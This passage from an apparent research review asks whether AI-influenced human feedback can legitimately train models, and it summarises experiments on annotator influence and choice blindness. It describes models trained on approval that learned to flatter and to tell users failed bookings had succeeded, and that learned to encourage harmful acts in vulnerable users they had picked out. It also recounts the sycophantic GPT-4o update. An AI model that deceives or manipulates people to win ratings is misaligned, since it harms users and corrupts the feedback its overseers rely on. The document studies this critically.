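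A model could undermine annotators' independence in the same way, by leading them to adopt its developer's outlook before they judge. This would be a problem even if their answers were sensible, just as a prosecutor who secretly coaches the jury taints the verdict even if the defendant is guilty. Annotators can still consider evidence and argument from others, as legislators do, and a model that corrects a factual mistake may leave annotators better able to decide. The standards for consent are useful here because they separate informing people from controlling them.

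An approval that a model has influenced may also keep some of its authority. Renzo treats consent, forgiveness and command as powers that people can exercise defectively. He imagines soldiers who are about to charge without waiting for orders, and a general who hurriedly orders the attack to save face. The order is binding but defective, because orders are meant to guide soldiers and this one follows what they were already going to do. Similarly, when a model steers people into approving what it already does, their approval follows the model's behavior instead of guiding it. In Renzo's view, a defective exercise of consent still changes what others may do, but may leave them owing an apology or an explanation. By analogy, the developer might have a duty to explain how an influenced approval came about.

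Few existing labels are exercises of authority in Coyne's sense. He names only two notable papers that clearly reflect the authority model, and paid workers whom a company has screened for agreement have little in common with a legislature. He also recommends the model only for some questions, such as whether a chatbot should take a stance on a political controversy, and would leave the chatbot's tone largely to its designers.

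This narrows the analogy, but it applies again when companies claim more for their data than they can justify. Coyne warns that a developer may present its annotators as independent experts or representatives while keeping control, so that responsibility seems to pass to the annotators. Similarly, a company that defends a flattering model by saying "users chose this" treats clicks as a mandate, so it needs to show that the choices were the users' own. Even if they were, each user has authority mainly over her own affairs. She can tell an assistant to be brief with her, but a click used for training also helps determine how the assistant answers millions of other people.

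### If every preference has been influenced

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research on how preferences change. For example, people favour a treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the matching death rate, and they often come to like an option more after choosing it over another. Kanwal and Tran conclude that influence on preferences is neither bad nor avoidable. A standard that rejected labels for influence alone would therefore reject every label.

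But research ethics has never set such a standard. Even Faden and Beauchamp's demanding theory requires only that a choice be substantially autonomous. It is harder to explain why a chatbot's influence should worry developers more than a parent's or a novelist's. The main reason, which Kanwal and Tran give, is that an AI system helps produce the signals its developer then trains it on. A developer that looks only at whether people are satisfied can't tell a system that respects them from one that has changed what they want.

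Advertisers are a closer parallel than parents, because they measure the behaviour they have tried to produce and use the results to adjust the next campaign. But sales after a campaign show, at most, that it worked, and nobody treats them as evidence of what people would have bought without it.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) goes further, arguing that if a system's operation shapes people's preferences, satisfying those preferences shapes people rather than serving them. That is too strong, since a music service that teaches someone to love jazz has plausibly both shaped and served that person. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) gives a more useful test. It distinguishes satisfying a preference that a system induced from serving an informed commitment that the person endorses on reflection and can revise. It also considers whether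 people have meaningful options, understand the consequences, and can refuse or leave. These conditions come from welfare economics, but they overlap heavily with those for valid consent, which partly supports the analogy.

### One decision or thousands

Consent suits decisions with clear limits. Pistilli and Trevelin describe a patient who agrees to a specific procedure, with known risks, by identifiable practitioners, within a set period. But a chatbot user may click a thumbs-up in a second and forget it. Nobody could investigate whether each click was voluntary, and the four-condition test of Appelbaum and colleagues would be far too demanding for a click.

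But researchers don't ask for fresh consent before every measurement either. A volunteer in a sleep study can agree once to a month of readings. Developers could likewise examine the conditions in which people supply labels, such as whether the model being rated also advises the person rating it. This answers the practical objection better than it answers the problem of time. The father might have fully understood the training setting when he switched it on and still had no idea how a year of use would change him.

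Users are free to stop at any point, but *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding* (Healey, 2022) gives a reason to doubt that this is enough. It describes a woman who can put up a physical barrier whenever her husband tries to have sex with her against her will. She controls what happens, but their relationship is still seriously defective if she has to use the barrier because he doesn't treat her consent as a limit on what he may do. Healey's argument concerns close relationships, and a software company owes its users much less than a husband owes his wife, but a user's freedom to leave still doesn't show that the company is taking guidance from what she wants rather than working to change it.

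### Whether influence averages out

Developers train on the pooled judgements of many people, so random errors in individual judgements tend to cancel out. If a hundred fathers have their arms jogged, some will accidentally select the shorter story and others the longer one. But if a model's flattery pushes everyone towards the same answer, the errors don't cancel, and collecting more labels only measures the distorted result more precisely. In the earlier example, where influence raised answer A's share from 70% to 80%, surveying 100,000 people instead of 100 would bring the estimate closer to 80%.

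*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* states the two usual assumptions behind the wisdom of crowds, that people's errors are uncorrelated and that people are right on average. Earlier studies disagree about what happens when people see one another's estimates, with some finding better judgements and others finding bias and herding.

An experiment with AI suggestions shows that pooling several annotators' labels doesn't remove the suggestions' effect. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 annotators to identify themes in excerpts from community conversations, such as discussions of vaccines in New York. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Annotators who saw a language model's suggestions worked no faster than the others, but they felt more confident and took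 the suggestions often enough to change the distribution of labels significantly. Language models also scored better when graded against the labels made with suggestions. The annotators were identifying themes rather than choosing the answers they liked, so the effect may be a different size in preference data.

Judges may therefore agree because the label is correct or because they share a bias. *JABER* (2026) presents a quality-control method for labels from humans and AI models that keeps both explanations open as new judgements arrive. Errors can also lean one way without an AI suggestion. In a second dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. It is not yet known whether leaving them out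 would produce a better reward model.

Pooling also doesn't fix the other two kinds of failure. A company that uses a million people's data without permission has wronged each of them. And a single source that improperly sways many voters might invalidate an election, though one bribed voter rarely does.

### If preferences are the wrong target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the idea that AI systems should aim to satisfy preferences at all. In their view, people construct preferences from deeper values and reasons, and a developer who records only the preference loses the reasons. Preferences also change, conflict with one another and adapt to bad circumstances. One can call a person's later preference better informed than her earlier one if she has learned a new fact, but not if she has merely adapted to an oppressive or addictive environment.

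They propose aligning each system with standards that suit its role. A general-purpose assistant would be aligned with the ideal of a good assistant, one that respects people's values, leaves hard choices to them and avoids manipulating them. They argue that much of RLHF already works this way, because annotators usually judge how well an answer meets a criterion such as helpfulness or truthfulness. On this view, the labels are data about the standard the system should meet.

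This is a serious challenge to the consent analogy. If labels are only evidence about what good assistance is, the father's preference doesn't need any authority of its own, and influence matters only when it makes the evidence misleading. That seems broadly right for trained annotators applying written criteria, but it fits user feedback less well. A person who taps a heart under a chatbot's message hasn't judged it against any stated criterion, and a developer that rewards a model for messages that are predicted to get hearts is training it to please people.

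The proposal also shifts the question of voluntariness from ratings to agreement, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in AI systems to negotiate and agree on the standards. Agreement is much closer to consent than a thumbs-up is, but AI can influence it too. If people learned what to expect of a good assistant mainly from assistants that companies trained to win their approval, they may agree to a standard they picked up from those companies' products.

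## How much does AI change the preferences people report?

Measuring how much AI changes a preference requires a comparison with people who weren't influenced in the same way, so researchers usually assign people at random to different versions of a task or a chatbot. These experiments range from a single click to a month of daily conversations, and they don't all measure the same thing. Someone may give a different label because she reads the question differently, now believes something new about the answers, or wants something different.

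### When someone else swaps the choice

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, gave 50 online workers a standard annotation task in which each picked the better chatbot answer in 20 pairs from a public preference dataset. For half of the pairs, a new page then showed the chosen answer again and asked for a written reason. On four of these pages per worker, Wu secretly showed the rejected answer instead, under the words "You selected this response as the better one." The workers objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, and 39 workers missed all four.

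Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the original experiment, people chose between photographs of two faces. Experimenters then swapped the photographs, so people explained their choice while looking at the face they had rejected. They missed 87% of the swaps. One of Wu's participants had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the other answer as specific and accurate, even though it wrongly described Lucifer as a planet.

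Most of the written reasons are less striking than that one. In 69 of the 200 cases, the reason fitted the answer the person had chosen, which was no longer on the screen. In 42 it drew on the swapped-in answer, and in 71 it was too vague to match to either. So there is clear evidence in only about a fifth of the cases that someone adopted a judgement they hadn't made.

Wu's experiment shows that annotators may not notice when a system misreports their choice to them. It doesn't show that anything changed the original label or the preference behind it, because Wu, not an AI, made the swaps, and did so after the person had clicked. Annotators may miss fewer swaps in professional work, where the annotation tool often keeps both answers on the screen. Swaps can change later preferences. In earlier studies that Wu cites, swapped faces affected people's later choices, and swapped answers to political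 questions shifted their voting intentions. Nobody has yet tested whether swapped chatbot answers have this effect.

Replacing people with AI judges doesn't remove the problem. Wu tested fifteen language models, all older than the leading models of late 2026, on 200 pairs from the same dataset. Each model chose an answer and explained why. In the next message, Wu calmly told it that it had made the opposite choice and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. But the models could still read their earlier explanations. When Wu had them state a choice without explaining it, four models became significantly easier to fool, and DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still caught almost every error.

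Open pressure was much more effective than quiet misreporting. In another condition, the message reported the model's choice correctly but added, without giving a reason, that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. Among the thirteen models with usable results, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. Unlike the human experiment, this one produced changed labels.

### What wrong labels do to a reward model

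Wu's third experiment tested how many wrong labels it takes to weaken a reward model's signal. Wu flipped a random share of the labels in 160,800 training pairs and trained two reward models on the result, one with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and one with 2 billion. Wu measured the signal's strength as the average gap in score between the answer people had chosen and the one they had rejected. Flipping about 16% of the labels halved that gap in the smaller model, and flipping about 33% halved it in the larger one.

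Developers commonly check a reward model by its accuracy, the share of new pairs in which it scores the answer people preferred above the other. The damage was hard to see by that measure. The smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels flipped and by 4.5 points with 30% flipped.

The Bradley-Terry formula explains most of the difference. In the earlier example, 70 people in 100 chose answer A, which gave a gap of 0.85. Suppose someone flips 24 of the 100 labels at random. A loses about 17 of its 70 votes and gains about 7 of B's 30, which leaves it with about 60. The gap falls to ln(60/40), or about 0.41, less than half its original size. But A still has the higher score, so an accuracy test counts the pair as correct.

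Errors on close calls do much more harm than errors on clear ones. When Wu flipped the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps, the reward signal almost disappeared, but flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Judges may also be easiest to sway on close calls. The AI judges were more likely to accept a false report of their choice when they had initially disagreed with the human label, and Wu treats that disagreement as a sign of a weak preference.

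Wu tested whether a weaker signal leads to worse answers by generating 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, having each reward model select the answer it scored highest, and scoring the selected answers with a reward model trained on the original labels. With half the labels flipped, the selected answers were no better than random ones. Yet the corrupted reward model's own scores for its selections rose as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer watching those scores would have seen steady improvement. Flipping half the labels is an extreme case, because it leaves no information about which answer people preferred. Wu also did not train a language model on the corrupted scores.

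These thresholds apply to random errors, which shrink the gap between two answers, whereas flattery that favours one answer widens it. If the people who labelled the test pairs had been under the same influence, accuracy might not fall at all, because the reward model's scores would match their labels. The 91% from the human experiment cannot be compared with the threshold of a sixth to a third, because it measures how many deliberate swaps people missed, not how many ordinary labels are wrong.

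### Suggestions and the wording of questions

Schroeder and colleagues had 410 annotators identify themes in conversation excerpts. Some worked without AI suggestions, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 as a plain list, as a list marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted. Among annotators who worked without suggestions, 40% of GPT-4's labels had majority support, compared with 81% to 87% among those who saw them, depending on the display. All five annotators agreed with a suggested label 8% of the time when they worked without suggestions and 38% of the time when the label was already highlighted.

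Shifts of this size can change a study's conclusions. One theme was that a speaker had based a decision about vaccination on data. Unaided annotators found it in 4 of 200 excerpts, while annotators with a list of suggestions found it in 19. GPT-4's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and wrongly added labels, also rose, from 0.47 against the labels of unaided annotators to 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions.

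It is hard to say whether the suggestions made the labels worse, because the themes were open to interpretation, unaided annotators often disagreed, and there was no independent list of correct answers. Annotators with suggestions did no worse on questions that checked whether they had understood the task. The suggestions changed the labels, and perhaps what annotators believed about the excerpts, but the experiment didn't measure preferences. The researchers used the labels to evaluate models, not to train them. The annotators were crowdworkers with no connection to the communities in the conversations, and people who knew those communities might have resisted the suggestions more.

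The wording of a question can also change labels, without any AI involved. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) deliberately influenced people so that their choices would better fit the formula a training method assumes. Participants compared short routes taken by a delivery vehicle in a simple computer game. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin, and gained 50 for reaching the goal. One route might collect more points along the way while another reflected better decisions about reaching the goal, and a person could sensibly prefer either. The researchers compare this to winning a lottery, which is a good outcome even though buying the ticket was a poor decision.

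The researchers tried three kinds of influence. They showed groups of about 40 people a number for each route, either the points it collected or how far it fell short of the best possible play. They taught groups of ten to calculate one of those numbers themselves. For groups of nine, they changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to one about immediate outcomes or one about good decision-making.

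Showing people the numbers moved their choices significantly towards the intended rule, and so did teaching them to calculate. The question about immediate outcomes had a small but significant effect, and the question about decision-making had no significant effect. Teaching carried over to a second game only for the simpler rule of counting points. In a version of the game that included chance, neither of the new questions moved people significantly in the intended direction. But with nine or ten people in a group, a null result is weak evidence of no effect.

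Unusually, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained on the labels they had influenced. They fitted reward functions, the rules that score behaviour in the game, to each group's choices. In most cases, the influenced labels produced better reward functions than labels from people nobody had tried to influence. The labels from one group, the people who had learned to count points, produced worse ones.

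So influence on annotators can improve training data. The researchers could tell that it had improved the data here because they had written the scoring system and taught it to every participant. They changed how people expressed a goal while keeping the goal fixed. A developer who collects opinions on condolence letters has no scoring system to check the labels against.

### Agreement and covert promotion

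Unlike labelling tools, chatbots talk to the person who rates them. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026), 1,000 people spent three to five minutes talking with a version of GPT-5 about a topic such as whether space exploration is worth the money. The researchers randomly instructed the model to argue one side or the other. People rated it as more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive when it shared the opinion they already held. Matching the model's personality to the user's had little or no effect, though introverts rated an introverted assistant as less trustworthy and competent.

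These ratings measure competence poorly if they go up whenever the assistant agrees with the user. The researchers didn't train a model on the ratings. Their participants judged the assistant as a whole after arguing about a topic they hadn't chosen, so agreement may have a smaller or larger effect when someone gives a thumbs-up to a single response, such as a recipe or a cover letter.

Advertising is a clearer test, because the sponsor's interest can differ from the user's. In *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), 179 people used a chatbot for tasks such as planning meals and writing stories. For some, the chatbot worked personalised product promotions into its answers. With GPT-4o, people rated answers with unlabelled promotions as more credible and helpful than answers without promotions. Some mistook the product links for references. Other participants saw a small "Sponsored"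 link beside each answer with a promotion, and about half didn't notice it.

The promotions may have made the answers worse. In a separate test on a smaller model, the team used GPT-4o to grade the answers, and the version that promoted products scored lower in every category. People may therefore have preferred worse answers, but the two tests used different tasks and models, so they don't prove it. The effect on people also depended on the model. Participants who saw unlabelled promotions from the weaker GPT-3.5 felt more negatively about the products than any other group did.

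When the researchers later asked about advertising directly, many participants called it manipulative or intrusive. If they had given a thumbs-up half an hour earlier, some might have wanted to take it back. The team collected ratings and comments from about 30 people in each group but didn't train any model on them. Two of the researchers, Tang and Shin (2026), conclude in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* that companies could easily use chatbots for covert advertising that manipulates people. Ratings alone can't establish that, because a person may like an answer and still ignore the product in it.

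*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured what people chose. The researchers asked 2,012 frequent readers of e-books to pick a book from a real catalogue, which they could keep. They randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better than the rest on average, and about 20% of people would have picked one by chance. Some participants used an ordinary search page. Others talked to one of five leading models of the time, which either just listed the sponsored books first or tried to persuade people to choose them.

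Afterwards the researchers asked people whether anything had steered them, and towards which books. The detection score in the table is the share of the books people named that were sponsored, counting anyone who noticed nothing as zero. The last column gives the change, after people learned which books were sponsored, in the share who kept their book instead of swapping it for a dollar.

| How people found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in keeping the book after the reveal |
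|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

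Persuasion by a chatbot nearly tripled the share of people who chose a sponsored book. Moving from a search page to a chatbot made no significant difference by itself, so the increase came from the model's arguments. Warnings and labels didn't reduce the effect significantly. The effect was weaker when the chatbot hid its aim, but people still chose almost twice as many sponsored books as they did with the search page. The five models were about equally persuasive.

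People who had been talked into a book valued it about as much as other people valued theirs. When the researchers offered everyone a dollar in place of the book, between 30% and 39% kept the book, depending on the group, and the groups did not differ significantly. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had created real interest in the books. But more than 60% of people in every group preferred a dollar to the book they had just chosen. Few of them can have had a strong preference to overcome, and a chatbot might have far less effect on which job or medical treatment someone chooses.

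To test whether the preference lasted, the researchers offered people a dollar for their book a second time, after revealing which books were sponsored. Most people who had kept their book the first time kept it again. The drop of about five points in the persuasion groups is a net loss of roughly one in seven of them. Even the group with warnings and labels changed their minds at this rate, which suggests that the warnings hadn't fully registered. This is a limited test of persistence because it came minutes after the first choice. It also offered people a dollar rather than another look at the catalogue, so it can't show whether they would now have picked a different book.

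The experiment therefore shows that people's choices changed, and probably their beliefs about which book was worth having. It doesn't show a lasting change in what people like to read, and the researchers didn't use the choices for training. They had also told the models to promote particular books, so an assistant without such instructions might steer people much less, or in directions nobody has thought to measure.

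### Four weeks with a warmer chatbot

Lasting change is harder to study because researchers have to control a chatbot's behaviour for weeks. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did this with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the internal activity of the model Llama-3.1-70B. Adding the vector made the model seek a relationship with the user, for example by joking, claiming its own feelings and experiences, and showing interest in a closer bond. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers compared five settings between −1 and +1. They preferred this method to written instructions partly because a user can get a model to stop following them.

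They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of the settings and asked them to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed personal and emotional topics, and half debated government policy. For some participants the model could also draw on earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a survey about a month later.

Over the four weeks, people rated the warm settings an average of 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100, but not more helpful. Appeal peaked at a setting of +0.5 and was lower at +1, where the model may have seemed too friendly for a machine. The researchers scored 100 existing models and estimated that the median model released in 2025 corresponded to a setting of 0.28, a little below the peak.

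In the first conversation, people rated the warm settings 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the difference was 4 points. People had grown slightly tired of the warm chatbots and slightly fonder of the cold ones. Developers often collect preferences after a single interaction, so their data would overstate how much people favour warmth after a month. Both the early and late ratings may accurately report how the conversation felt that day.

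Kirk and colleagues also tested whether liking a chatbot and wanting more of it change together. Addiction researchers separate the two because people can keep craving something even as they enjoy it less. The study measured wanting mainly by how sad people felt each week that their conversations were over. This sadness was 6 points higher for the warm settings, and it rose by about 2 points a week across all settings, slightly faster for the warmer ones. Over the same weeks, people felt less and less understood by the chatbot.

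On average, then, liking and wanting diverged for the warm chatbots, but the evidence for this is weaker than the averages suggest. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose their daily conversations, so part of the rise may be due to the study ending. Individuals also differed. The largest group, 45%, came to like and want the chatbot more, 18% came to like and want it less, and 14% liked it more without wanting it more. Only 23% showed the worrying pattern of wanting it more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who get a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one extra person will develop that pattern.

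Participants could also choose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end. Of those who had talked to it for a month, 44% did, but the rate was not significantly higher for the warm settings than for the cold ones.

The best evidence of a changed preference is that, after four weeks, people who had talked to a warm chatbot rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in the future than those who had talked to a cold one, after adjusting for their initial answers. Among people who had only one session, the difference a month later was 1.3 points and not statistically significant. A month with a warm chatbot also made people about 5 points more inclined to think that AI systems are really conscious, while a single session had no significant effect on this belief.

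This is closer than any other experiment to the case of the woman who gradually stopped wanting to write her own messages to her sister. But participants answered the question on the last day of the four weeks, so nobody knows whether their new interest in AI companions would have lasted through a month without one. They also reported only what they intended to do, and they may not do it.

The warm chatbots had no measurable effect on people's emotional health or social lives, though they lifted people's mood a little after each conversation. Letting the model draw on earlier conversations mostly made no difference, even though participants noticed that it remembered. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who debated policy. The researchers did not train any model on the participants' ratings.

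Ordinary use differs from this trial in ways that could make the effects larger or smaller. The researchers paid people to talk for a few minutes a day and gave them a menu of topics, whereas ordinary users decide when to open a chatbot and how long to stay. In a survey before the trial, 33% of participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 4% did so daily. Heavy users of AI were about eleven times as likely as others to have used it for these purposes. The people with the most exposure are therefore unusual, and an average across the general population may not describe them well. Sharma and colleagues studied real conversations and found that users approved more of conversations that had more potential to disempower them. But without random assignment, they couldn't tell whether the chatbot had changed what those users wanted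 or given them what they already wanted.

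## Does training on approval reward models for influencing their judges?

Chatbots can change what people choose and how they rate an answer. When a developer trains a model on those ratings, the next version does more of whatever raised them, including influencing the people who give the ratings.

### How influence can pay without a plan

Suppose the man who asks a chatbot about his plan to open a café is one of thousands of people with similar plans. The chatbot's answers vary at random, so some praise the plan before giving a forecast and others give only the forecast. The forecasts are equally good. If 60% of the people who got only a forecast click thumbs-up, and 70% of those who also got praise do, training on the clicks will make praise more common. The next version will praise more people, but the warmth of its praise will vary, so the next round of training can select among degrees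 of warmth. The model never has to predict how the man will react or have any goal concerning him, because training reinforces whatever came before high ratings.

*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) points out that pairwise labels record which answer a rater preferred but not why, so training can reinforce a bias that tends to appear in better answers.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this process makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. They start with the reward model, which scores both answers that agree with the user and answers that correct him. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction can shift the scores of one group relative to the other. For each such pair, let q be the probability that a judge prefers the agreeing answer. If judges' choices fit the Bradley-Terry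 formula, agreeing answers get a higher average score than corrections exactly when the average of ln(q / (1 − q)) over these pairs is positive.

Even when judges favour agreement in most comparisons, a few very good corrections in the data can lead the reward model to score corrections higher overall. Suppose there is one agreeing answer and ten equally likely corrections. Judges prefer the agreeing answer to nine of the corrections by 55% to 45%, but the tenth correction is unusually clear and beats it by 95% to 5%. The average log-odds in favour of the agreeing answer are about −0.11, so corrections score higher overall.

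Next comes the training of the language model. If p is the share of answers that agreed with the user before training and p′ is the share afterwards, then at the optimum

p′ / (1 − p′) = [p / (1 − p)] × M₁ / M₀

where M₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over agreeing answers, M₀ is the same average over corrections, and β is again the weight on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 0.5 higher than every correction. A model that began by agreeing with 20% of mistaken users will agree with 29% after training if β is 1, and with 65% if β is 0.25. A model that began at 1% will reach only about 7% even with the weaker penalty, so a model that rarely gives in to start with has some protection. When β is small, though, a handful of agreeing answers with very high scores can make M₁ larger than M₀ even if agreeing answers score worse on average.

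The researchers tested publicly available reward models on factual questions to which they had added a user's wrong guess or an objection to the right answer. They generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections for each question. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from more candidates made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others. Optimising for approval can therefore make a model more likely to correct people or more likely to agree with them, depending on what the reward model has learned. However, in their experiment, a model agreed with mistaken users more often after reinforcement learning than before it.

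Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, since someone with a false belief will tend to think an answer repeating it is correct. They haven't tested this. If they are right, user feedback is especially prone to the problem, because users nearly always rate answers to their own questions.

The timing of the reward limits which kinds of influence training can reinforce. A click straight after an answer can reward praise or a false claim, because both work before the click, but it can't directly reward an answer for making someone more dependent a year later. To do that, training would have to credit early answers with what the person does much later. Formal models of changing preferences make precise this difference between immediate and delayed credit. Slow changes can still affect the data. If years of use have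 led people to prefer finished messages, their new clicks will reflect that preference, even though no earlier round of training rewarded the change.

### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the effects of training on approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model. In each round, the model answered simulated users, and a second language model playing those users rated the answers. The researchers trained the model on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. Conversations lasted one or two exchanges and began from about 128,000 situations in four settings.

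In two of the settings, training mostly produced flattery, which gave users what they already wanted. Users in the therapy setting said they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and approved of a chatbot that supported them. The model responded sensibly at first but encouraged them after training. In the political setting, users' questions revealed their opinions, and the model learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme views.

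In the booking setting, users asked the model to book something such as a flight, but its booking tool always failed, and they couldn't see the failure. After training, the model often deceived them by saying that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A user who approves of a booking that doesn't exist has clearly given an influenced rating.

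In the advice setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. The researchers designed the simulation so that users who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the chatbot more highly. Training led the chatbot to leave out the drawbacks, and far more users went ahead. This is the clearest case of a model earning approval by changing the person who gives it, although the researchers call the simulation unrealistic.

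They then made the therapy setting more realistic by having most users give sensible feedback. Even when only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage them, while behaving well with almost everyone else. Targeting these users earns the model the most approval. If 98 users in 100 approve only of honest advice and the other two only of encouragement, giving everyone honest advice pleases 98, but giving each group what it approves of pleases all 100. The descriptions of the vulnerable users usually implied that they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, but the result held when the researchers removed that hint.

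Real assistants react to information about the user. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, gave 14 models messages that invited inappropriate agreement, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the fictional sender. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made no significant difference. The results show that the information a model would need for targeting can already change its answers, but not that training on approval caused this.

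Annotators are harder to target than users. As Williams and colleagues note, a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so training rewards only tactics that work on annotators in general. Targeting becomes easier when annotators hold the conversations themselves.

The usual safety measures did badly in these experiments. The trained models often scored about the same as before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, there was no difference. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this stopped the trained model from lying that bookings had succeeded, but it talked users out of booking instead, which the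 filter was less likely to catch.

The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, which it hadn't done during training. In this reasoning, the model almost always presented harmful replies as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. It often showed a willingness to deceive people for their own good, and it very rarely stated a harmful aim. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so this is weak evidence for or against harmful intent.

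These results apply to real products only to the extent that real users resemble the simulated ones. The researchers chose settings where they expected harmful behaviour and wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward it, so the experiments show what training does with exploitable feedback but not how often real people give it. They argue that a small minority of such users is enough to produce the behaviour, and the 2% result supports this if real conversations identify vulnerable people as clearly as the invented descriptions did. The models were also small by current standards, although versions of Google's Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion parameters behaved similarly. Rewarding conversations of up to ten steps, which in theory should favour subtler manipulation, made training unstable and didn't noticeably increase the harm. For evidence from real people, the researchers cite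 Wen and colleagues, who found that RLHF can lead models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding answers.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case from a real product. The company finished releasing it on Friday, 25 April. Besides flattering users, the new version endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

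The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

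The company hasn't published the weights it used, but an example with invented numbers shows how a modest change could reverse which answer training favors. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.3 lower than a frank one on the main signal and 0.5 higher on predicted clicks. If clicks have a weight of 0.5, the flattering answer scores 0.05 lower overall. If the weight rises to 0.7, it scores 0.05 higher, and training starts to favor it.

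Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. The group seemed to like it. The company's automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were mostly concerned about its tone and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' approval, despite the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

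The A/B test was not an independent check, because it counted thumbs-up clicks among its measures. If users' clicks favour flattery, a model trained on clicks will do well in a test that counts them. The expert testers judged the model against OpenAI's written principles for its behaviour, and they were the only people in the process who noticed something wrong.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to revise its training methods and let more users test models before release. In a longer account a few days later, it said it would also add tests for sycophancy to its release process, treat problems with a model's personality or honesty as grounds for stopping a release even when A/B tests look good, and give more weight to hands-on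 testing. These changes reduce the influence of user approval on what gets released but don't remove it from training.

The episode is only suggestive evidence about cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. Meta's controlled experiment with heart reactions isolates the effect of training on clicks much better. The episode also doesn't show that the model changed anyone's judgement. Users may have already liked flattery, in which case the update catered too much to a taste they already had.

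### What Claude users approved of

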